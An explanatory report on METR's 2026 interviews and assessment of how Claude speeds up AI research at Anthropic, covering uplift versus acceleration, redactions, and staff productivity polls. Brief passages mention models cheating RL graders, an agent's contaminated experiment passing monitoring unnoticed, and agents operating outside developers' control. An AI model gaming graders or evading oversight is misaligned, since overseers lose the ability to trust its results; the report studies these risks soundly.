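# How Anthropic researchers use Claude to develop AI: METR's 2026 interviews and the evidence around them

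## How an AI company does research, and where a model can help

Anthropic is an American company that makes Claude, a family of large language models (programs that take in text and produce text, including code). Its staff also use Claude for AI R&D, the research and engineering that goes into making better AI models. If a better model speeds up this work, the next one may arrive sooner and speed it up further. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, given enough computing power, an AI system might one day design and develop its own successor, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. The company said that it had not reached this point, and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

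METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, including how well they can carry out AI R&D. It takes no payment from companies for its evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and reviewed internal data. METR's main estimate, published in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Judging Claude's part in that speedup requires some idea of what researchers at such a company do.

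### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most of the work goes into two kinds of training. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the text already contains them. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language, programming and the world, but it only continues text.

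Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to do a job. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores the attempt, for instance by running the program's tests. The algorithm then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. RL is easiest where a computer can check the result, so it suits what researchers call well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable outcome. Otherwise, a person or another model has to judge the attempt, and the judgement may be wrong.

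Pretraining researchers study, among other things, which text to use and how to arrange the model's internal structure. RL researchers study which tasks to set and how to score them so that the model can't earn points by cheating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it measurements on both pretraining and RL.

### One turn of the research cycle

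Suppose a company's newest model writes good short programs but makes mistakes in long ones. Someone has to decide to work on this weakness ahead of the model's others. The work will occupy people and hardware for days or weeks, and it may be months before anyone can tell whether the decision was a good one.

Next, a researcher needs an idea about what to improve. Perhaps the pretraining text contains too few large programs, or the RL tasks are all too short. To test the second idea, the researcher could train two copies of a small model, one on the usual tasks and the other on a mixture with longer tasks, using the same amount of computation for each, and then compare them on long programs that neither has seen. In a good experiment, the researcher defines success before anyone sees a result. The researcher also has to decide how small the test models can be, which is difficult because small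 models take less computation to train, but an improvement in a small model sometimes disappears in a large one.

The next step is to write the code, which includes the longer tasks, the grader, the script that starts the training and the program that records the scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people had skipped certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

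The finished experiment needs specialised chips to run on, and even a rich company has a limited number. Some of the computation goes into training models (training compute) and some is available for research, including experiments like this one (R&D compute). How the company divides its chips is one of the three things Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Forethought, a research organisation, names two obstacles at this step that better software engineers can't remove just by writing code faster. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at the same time, and training a new generation of model can take months. Forethought also points out that better algorithms have historically let researchers get more out of each experiment and each training run, so research can ease both limits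 to some degree.

When the run ends, somebody analyses the result. If the model with longer tasks scores four points higher, the longer tasks may be the cause, but so may luck or a bug in the grader that rewards long answers. Much of this work is routine investigation, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing or why a model did badly on one test. The researcher then might drop the idea, repeat the experiment with a larger model, or put the change into the company's next big training run, and each choice leads to a new question.

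Anthropic divides this work into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude could take on an engineering problem when given only the goal, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. It compared these levels of work to the stages of a career. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. By that description, Claude was strong at carrying out the work but weak at choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer.

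One objection is that a model without good judgement about problems is only a fast assistant. Anthropic's own reply to this was that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that progress in between consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That is a plausible description of the field, though it comes from the company that sells the assistant. But judgement remains just as important, because experiments that take almost no human time to set up still need chips to run. A laboratory with far more ready-made experiments than chips has to be choosier than before, and Anthropic concedes as much when it writes that the question shifts towards which experiments are worth running.

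### From snippets to agents

Anthropic says its employees wrote their own code and documents from 2021 to 2023, as at any other technology company, so Claude had no part in the middle of the cycle. From 2023 to 2025 they used chatbots for small pieces of the job. They would ask for a few lines of code, copy the reply into a text editor, run it themselves, and take any error message back to the chatbot.

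An agent removes most of those hand-offs. It is a model running in a software loop that lets it use tools. A person states a goal, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next action, and the loop continues until the model stops or someone interrupts it. Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, as a research preview in February 2025. Early coding agents wrote and edited code, sometimes whole files. Anthropic wrote that by June 2026, agents were also running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

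The longer stretches became possible because models got better at keeping track of what they were doing. The usual measure, developed by METR, is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person, not the model, would take. Anthropic's account gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The figures come from software tasks with checkable results, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can choose a research question.

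Long-running agents also change what people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The models in order

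How useful people say Claude is depends heavily on which model they mean, and during 2026 that changed every couple of months. Staff also get models before the public does. Anthropic's researchers were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, but its system card, the company's description of the model's abilities and risks, is from April.

METR published its evaluation of the next model in this line, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its November assessment, METR called the internal models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their dates appear in an appendix, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

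| Model | Date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | System card; staff had the model by March |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | METR's evaluation |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | End of training |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR's evaluation |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | End of training |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | End of training |

Model 3 is related to a public model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR tested a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 before its release, and METR's assessment lists that snapshot as "Model 3 Early". Model 4 was the strongest of the group. It scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, while the public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. Anyone judging by public releases alone would therefore have underestimated the models Anthropic's researchers had in October.

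### Uplift and acceleration

Two different quantities go by the name of "speedup" in discussions of this subject, and mixing them up leads to large errors.

Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than the same person would without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a helpful way to picture an uplift of four. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical employees had no AI at all but could work four hours in the space of every one, without tiring. The four-fold gain has to cover everything they do, meetings and thinking included. (Redwood's name for this is "serial labor acceleration", but it is uplift in the sense used here.)

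This is a demanding standard, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Take a researcher who spends half of an eight-hour day coding and the other half on everything else. Claude makes the coding eight times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The four hours of coding shrink to half an hour, the other four hours stay as they were, and the day's work now takes four and a half hours. Eight divided by four and a half is about 1.8, so the whole job runs about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

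uplift = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Even if coding took no time, the uplift in this example could not exceed a factor of two. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

But the figure of 1.8 assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mixture of work. In practice, when coding takes less time, researchers try ideas they would once have skipped, and some of those ideas work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for this with a standard economic model in which research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding makes up half of that time, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The share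 of one half is a guess, roughly the middle of what people Kwa asked found reasonable. So the same eightfold gain in coding can give an uplift of 1.8 or 2.8, depending on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

Acceleration is how many times faster the company's models improve than they did in an earlier period. If they gained ten points a year on some fixed scale until 2025 and twenty points in the year after, the acceleration is two, whether the cause was more chips, more staff or one very good idea.

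Uplift compares a person with AI to the same person without it at the same moment, while acceleration compares one period with another. If AI had made every researcher three times as productive in both 2025 and 2026, uplift would be large in both years, but AI would explain none of the difference in pace between them. Only a rise in uplift can help explain acceleration, and even then, waiting for chips can limit how much the extra productivity speeds up research.

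This is why two estimates from October 2026 can both be right. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the acceleration at about two times. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. But even if the staff were right about their own speed, a researcher who writes the code for ten experiments in an afternoon may wait days for the hardware to run them, and all ten may fail.

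## What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR reached its estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its assessment a week later. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic's own staff had reached no consensus on the question METR was studying.

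METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of any change was due to AI. It did not run an experiment that assigned some researchers to work with Claude and others to work without it, so the assessment is a case study of one company. The first question requires comparing earlier and later models. The second is harder, because Anthropic was also hiring people and buying chips during the same months, and METR had to judge how much those changes could explain.

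### The data

According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, the material Anthropic supplied included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score on certain metrics. METR also had figures on headcount and AI usage, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it had employee surveys too.

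The benchmark scores are evidence of how fast the models improved. The compute and headcount figures let METR test explanations that don't involve Claude. For example, if training compute had started to grow much faster in late 2025, that alone might have produced better models. From the figures, METR confidently ruled this explanation out.

Brinsa also singles out the date each model became available to most employees as a useful record, since that is roughly when the model could begin to affect their research.

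Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might be above two. Readers of the public version could not tell that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that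 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models for this assessment. METR therefore depended largely on Anthropic's own measurements of those models. Because METR could not rerun the tests, it would have had to notice in the records if Anthropic had tested its newest model under more generous conditions than an older one.

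A company can also influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing which requests to grant. METR called the access "unprecedented", and Brinsa writes that it went beyond what the evaluators had expected, which makes it less likely that Anthropic deliberately steered the result. But METR could still have missed documents it didn't know to ask for.

Anthropic widened METR's access near the end of the engagement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Only two weeks of the acceleration study remained by then, so most of its evidence came from the earlier, narrower access.

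### Money and independence

Donations fund METR, but Anthropic let METR run its models free of charge. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

These tokens are worth money, and the benefit extends beyond one project. METR states on its website that companies it has worked with have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An organisation that studies the most advanced AI models can't do much without access to them, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even though none of them pays it a fee.

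Gyges (2026) went much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before the assessment came out, arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges's evidence includes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

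METR was there by invitation, so the point about authority is hard to dispute, but the one about independence is harder to settle. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic by writing that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. However, it isn't obvious which finding would have suited Anthropic best. Evidence that AI is rapidly improving AI may worry regulators and please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

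### What fifteen interviews can show

In its list of the data, METR calls the interviewees "relevant staff", and Brinsa describes them as researchers who could explain what the numbers meant. So they were people with particular knowledge, not a random sample of employees. Interviewing such people is a sensible way to learn how a research team works, but what they report depends a lot on who suggests the names, because a manager may think first of the colleagues who get the most out of Claude.

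Interviews of this kind are a good way to learn why something happened. A team member can explain why the team ran more experiments in September than in March, while a graph would show only the increase. Evaluators may also learn of a cause they had not considered, or find that an impressive number has a dull explanation. One credible account is enough to establish that something happens at all, such as Claude completing a certain kind of task without help.

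Interviews are much worse at establishing how common something is. Suppose METR had picked fifteen researchers at random and twelve had said Claude chose some of their experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the share among all researchers would run from about 55% to 93%. Interviews can also miss rare experiences altogether. If one researcher in ten got no benefit from Claude, fifteen random interviews would have about a one in five chance of including no such researcher. These figures are optimistic because they assume a random sample.

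More interviews at the same company would narrow those ranges, but they would not remove errors that the interviewees share. Anthropic's researchers use the same models and hear the same internal opinions about them, so most of them could overestimate how much Claude helps. Interview dates also matter, because people who spoke to METR at opposite ends of the engagement may have had different versions of Claude in mind.

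In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

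METR's estimate rests on internal records as well as the fifteen interviews, which would fail the same test on their own. METR could compare what people told it with those records. If a researcher credited Claude with a faster training method, METR could check whether the training metrics changed at about the right time. Agreement between the two would be considerably stronger evidence than either alone. The redactions do the most damage here, because a reader who sees the remark but not the metric can't tell whether they agreed.

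Interviews at one company are also weak evidence about the others. A rival with fewer chips, or with weaker models for its own staff to use, might benefit much less from the same work habits.

### The redaction rules

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

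Anthropic made heavy use of its right to cut material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and the notes in the body of the assessment cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions rely on hidden evidence. Readers are less able to judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions, because they can know that METR saw a certain metric without knowing how far it moved. METR also warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

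METR publicly concluded that it had found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, although it may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone who wants to know what happens next. Chan and Huamani add that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

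METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The METR team had seen this evidence and still did not agree unanimously on the main estimate. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, and the redacted evidence probably contains a lot of detail, but it does not seem to have settled the matter for the people who read it.

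Redaction was a much smaller problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, because evidence about how a company improves its models, and how quickly, comes close to advice on how to do it.

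### The argument over the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, also defended the cuts on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to move faster.

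There is a real safety argument for the cuts, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should hesitate to publish instructions for advancing it faster. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular cut served.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal." In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, had already argued that such reliance is a problem. Cotra considers talk of auditing AI companies premature, because an auditor needs settled methods and standard claims to check, and the study of how people might lose control of AI has neither. Cotra argues that the field can't develop them if it has to rely on opaque judgements. On this argument, a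 trustworthy evaluator can't fully replace published evidence, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good evaluation looks like.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published part of the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have passed the acceleration threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic sets that threshold at roughly a doubling in the speed of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

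The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the missing material. White accepted that withholding it made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic's agreement with METR carries some weight because the company has seen all the evidence, but it is not an independent check.

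Byrne (2026) answered on the same day. He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but disputed that this prevents Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This is a strong reply to Anthropic's reason, because rivals would see the details only if somebody leaked the confidential copy. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for the unredacted assessment by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

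## What the interviews say Claude does in the research work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026, while METR was still interviewing Anthropic staff. Chan and Huamani report that he credited recent advances mainly to recursive self-improvement, which he defined as AI's "growing ability to build the next generation of AI." That definition covers both a model that designs its successor and a model that writes code for human designers.

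METR heard something closer to the second. Brinsa describes METR's account as mainly about AI helping people do research, although staff also saw early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training. So people still ran the research with Claude as an assistant, but its help had changed which experiments they ran.

### Trying more ideas

According to Brinsa, the researcher who recalled people skipping experiments that took a day or two to implement also said that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. By this account, the gain came in turning an idea into an experiment that was ready to run. This doesn't show whether Claude came up with any of the ideas.

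The extra ideas are probably worse on average, because researchers had been skipping the ones that looked least promising. Suppose a team has a hundred ideas. Ten have a 30% chance each of improving the model, and the other ninety have a 2% chance each. If coding is slow, the team tests the best ten and can expect three improvements. If Claude reduces the coding time to almost nothing, the team can test all hundred and expect 4.8. The team then runs ten times as many experiments for 1.6 times as many expected improvements, and uses ten times as much computation if the experiments are all the same size.

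These numbers are invented, and an unlikely idea that works may help more than several safe improvements. But they show how a researcher can truthfully report trying far more ideas while the models improve much more modestly.

The remark is also one person's recollection. People might have tried more ideas partly because they had more chips or more colleagues. Comparing the number of experiments each researcher ran with the computing power each had would help separate these explanations.

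### Handing over the code and checking it

Anthropic's description of the coding work fits the researcher's remark. In June, Anthropic wrote that engineers direct Claude and review its code instead of writing it themselves. An engineer gives Claude a goal, Claude writes a program, and the engineer decides whether it is good enough to use. This is Anthropic's general account of its engineering, and METR did not establish it through its interviews.

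Review gets harder as the agents do more. In the employment study by Wilmers and colleagues, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, so each employee would have to follow six agents at once, all day, to watch all of that work as it happened. The study found that employees had turned instead to "meta-work", its term for building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the pipelines in which they run.

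Monitoring of this kind is a sensible response, but it catches some mistakes, such as a crashed program, much better than others. If an agent accidentally trains a small model on some of the problems that will later be used to test it, the program still runs, the score goes up, and the monitoring tool shows a successful experiment. To discover that the improvement isn't real, someone has to know what a believable score would look like or inspect the data.

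In September, Anthropic began reporting on how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, among other things.

The employment study covers the whole company, including people who sell products and process contracts, so it can't show how carefully a pretraining researcher reads Claude's code. Researchers may check more closely than other employees because a hidden error could ruin an expensive training run, or less closely when an experiment is small and cheap to repeat.

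### Contributing to model training

Chan and Huamani quote METR's most important public statement about the limits of Claude's role. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of the training process. This judgement covers only contributions that are highly significant, are made without help, and concern one of the most important parts of training.

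METR's statement is therefore consistent with Claude contributing a great deal to training. Claude might write most of the code for an important change to pretraining while a researcher guides it, which would be significant but not autonomous. It might work out by itself why a training run keeps crashing, though that may not be highly significant. It might also make a large improvement alone in a less important part of the process.

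It would be equally wrong to assume that Claude does all three, because the judgement only sets an upper limit on what Claude could do in October. Claude's actual abilities could have been well below that limit.

Anthropic's researchers told METR about significant "signs of life", the field's term for early results suggesting that a method can work at all. According to Chan and Huamani, METR took these to imply that highly significant, autonomous contributions could come soon.

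That prediction deserves some weight, because the researchers had seen attempts that outsiders had not. But a first success is weak evidence of reliability. If Claude found a useful change to a training method in one attempt out of twenty, it would be showing signs of life, and a person would still have to pick out the good result from the other nineteen. Whether that saved time would depend on how long each attempt took to check. A team could reject a bad change to a small model within hours, whereas rejecting a change whose faults appear only in a large model could take weeks and many chips.

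The published assessment does not show which stage of training Claude helps most, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Bot Mutiny notes that METR gave no separate figures for how much each stage had sped up or how much of that speedup was due to AI. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods were improving the models, and several intermediate measures that METR considered important. Those figures might have shown whether the extra experiments were leading to better training methods.

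### Interpreting results and choosing what to do next

A researcher who can set up more experiments still has to work out what the results mean. Brinsa points out that even a clear result does not settle which experiment should come next, and that this choice is harder. This is Brinsa's own observation, not a finding from the interviews, but it fits the gap Anthropic described in June between carrying out an experiment and choosing a goal.

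Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR was describing what the models can do, not how researchers spend their time. But choosing a research direction is a good example of a messy task, because nobody can grade the decision by running a test. If a team spends three months on a new training method and gets nothing, the method may have been a bad choice, or it may have been a reasonable bet that failed.

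Anthropic's hiring offers some indirect evidence of how Claude has changed people's work. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Junior jobs also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's open technical positions. Both changes would fit with Claude having taken over much of the implementation and left people with more of the decisions.

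These findings don't prove that division, however. Managers may be hiring for the work they expect people to do next year, and a growing company might want more experienced staff for reasons that have little to do with Claude. The findings also cover only what managers look for, and don't show that people choose research directions better than Claude does.

### Hiring as a rival explanation

Brinsa reports that one researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. The researcher had access to Anthropic's best models and still thought additional people mattered more than AI. This fits the lack of consensus among Anthropic's staff about how much of the speedup came from AI.

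METR instead guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though it judged that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The researcher and METR could both be right if the researcher was thinking about the earlier period, in which case hiring might have started a speedup that Claude later continued.

They could also both be right about the same period, because hiring and AI multiply each other's effects. If a company doubles its research staff from 100 to 200 while Claude doubles what each person gets done, it produces four times as much research, ignoring limits such as chips. With only one of those changes, it would produce twice as much. Neither change contributed more than the other, so one researcher might credit the new colleagues and another might credit Claude without either misunderstanding what happened.

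The two causes are also hard to separate in practice. New employees use Claude from the start, and the company may hire different people if Claude does more of the implementation. To isolate the effect of hiring, METR would need to estimate what the larger staff would have achieved without Claude, and nobody at Anthropic was working without it.

### Where the work now gets stuck

The researcher who described skipped experiments was in effect describing an old bottleneck, the day or two it took to implement an idea. If that delay has shrunk, something else must now limit the work, such as a shortage of chips, time to interpret results or good ideas.

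METR examined whether bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR's public conclusion is that none clearly would. Researchers could still complain about many kinds of delays, since a shortage can slow a team down every day without stopping it from getting faster over the year.

Public information about the supply of chips is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between making models more capable and making them safer, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the engagement, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check could have given outsiders a better idea of how much computation was available for the work Claude was supposed to be speeding up, though it would not have shown how long an individual researcher waits for an experiment to start.

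Human attention is the bottleneck for which Anthropic has published direct evidence, in its employment study. Unlike a shortage of chips, this bottleneck could either ease or worsen as models improve. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking per task, but people will also give it more and longer tasks. If an agent makes half as many mistakes per task but does four times as many tasks, people have twice as many mistakes to find.

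## What staff say about their own productivity

The interviews describe how Claude changed the research work, but they don't quantify the change. Anthropic has tried to quantify it by asking its staff how much more they get done. Their answers rose from about 1.5 times in 2025 to about 12 times in October 2026, though the questions and the people answering them also changed.

The lowest figure comes from a 2025 survey of 132 people by Huang and colleagues. *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* (2026) reports that respondents used Claude for 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They also said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, which matters for interpreting the later polls.

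### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR puts the sample at fewer than 20 people and considers their answers consistent with an uplift of about 2x.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and readers of the risk report saw only a summary of the survey. METR found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a no in that summary, and one person is more than 5% of the sample. The mistake probably favoured Anthropic's argument, because a no presumably meant that the model could not do some part of a researcher's job.

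METR judged the survey to be weak evidence about risk, and recommended asking more people, changing the framing and offering finer answer options. Finer options matter because a model could improve a lot without changing the answers to a yes-or-no question. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, someone who thinks it could do a tenth of the job and someone who thinks it could do nine tenths will both answer no.

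METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. A larger sample would not fix this problem. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, a later model, to be well below its human engineers at automated AI R&D, even though Anthropic researchers had already reported a fourfold uplift from an older model.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the risk report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but the survey provided little evidence for that.

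### Four times the output in March

A much larger poll followed in March 2026, when 130 people from across Anthropic's research teams answered a question on Slack about Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the poll asked them to compare their output with the model to their output without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model.

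This question is better than asking people how productive they feel. It sets a clear baseline of no AI, so nobody should be comparing Mythos Preview with the previous Claude. It also excludes projects that exist only because Claude reduced the effort involved. But respondents still have to decide what counts as output, which for a researcher might mean code, completed experiments or results that somebody else can use.

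Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) had already reported the poll and called the result "consistent with our own internal experience of the model." Redwood Research found this hard to interpret, and asked what Anthropic meant by productivity and how much the company believed the figure of four.

Anthropic partly answered the second question in June. It expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It still found the overall claim plausible, and wrote that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI. Anthropic sells Claude and has little reason to lower the estimate, so the correction is believable. It is also vague, since uplifts of 3.5 and 2.5 are both somewhat lower than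 four.

### Twelve times as fast in October

Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which is the highest figure and the one with the weakest method. Cotra also gives a figure of about 12, from informal reports by staff.

METR may have given the polls so little weight because an emoji vote takes only a second. Slack also shows reactions to everyone in the channel as they come in, so late voters can see what their colleagues chose. People with the most to report may be more likely to vote. Votes could also depend on mood. One employee whom Anthropic quoted in June described days when everything seemed automated and other days when everything broke and it was impossible to understand why. That employee might vote very differently on those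 two days.

Taken literally, an uplift of 12 means that a researcher now does in a month what used to take a year. Amdahl's law makes this hard to believe as an average. A researcher who does the same mix of work as before can reach 12 only if the tasks Claude doesn't speed up used to take at most a twelfth of the time, which is 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. One hour of meetings a day that still takes an hour would limit the uplift to eight. Researchers who change their mix of work can exceed these limits.

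Many of the voters were probably thinking of the tasks they hand to Claude rather than their whole job. Another employee quoted in June said that people have the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them "an [order of magnitude] faster than before." That could be accurate for those steps even if the job as a whole speeds up far less.

The October and March figures are also hard to compare because March's is a median, the middle answer, while October's is an average. If five researchers answered 2, 3, 4, 6 and 45, their median would be 4 and their mean 12, so the same answers could produce both of Anthropic's headline figures. The gap can be large in real polls too. *wunan's shortform* quotes a comment on an earlier system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of two and a mean of more than three. If the October average was a mean, a few very high answers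 could account for a good part of the rise.

### Why sincere answers can be too high

People who estimate their own uplift have to guess how much they would have done without AI. METR's trial of 16 software developers in early 2025 compared such estimates with how long the work took. On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

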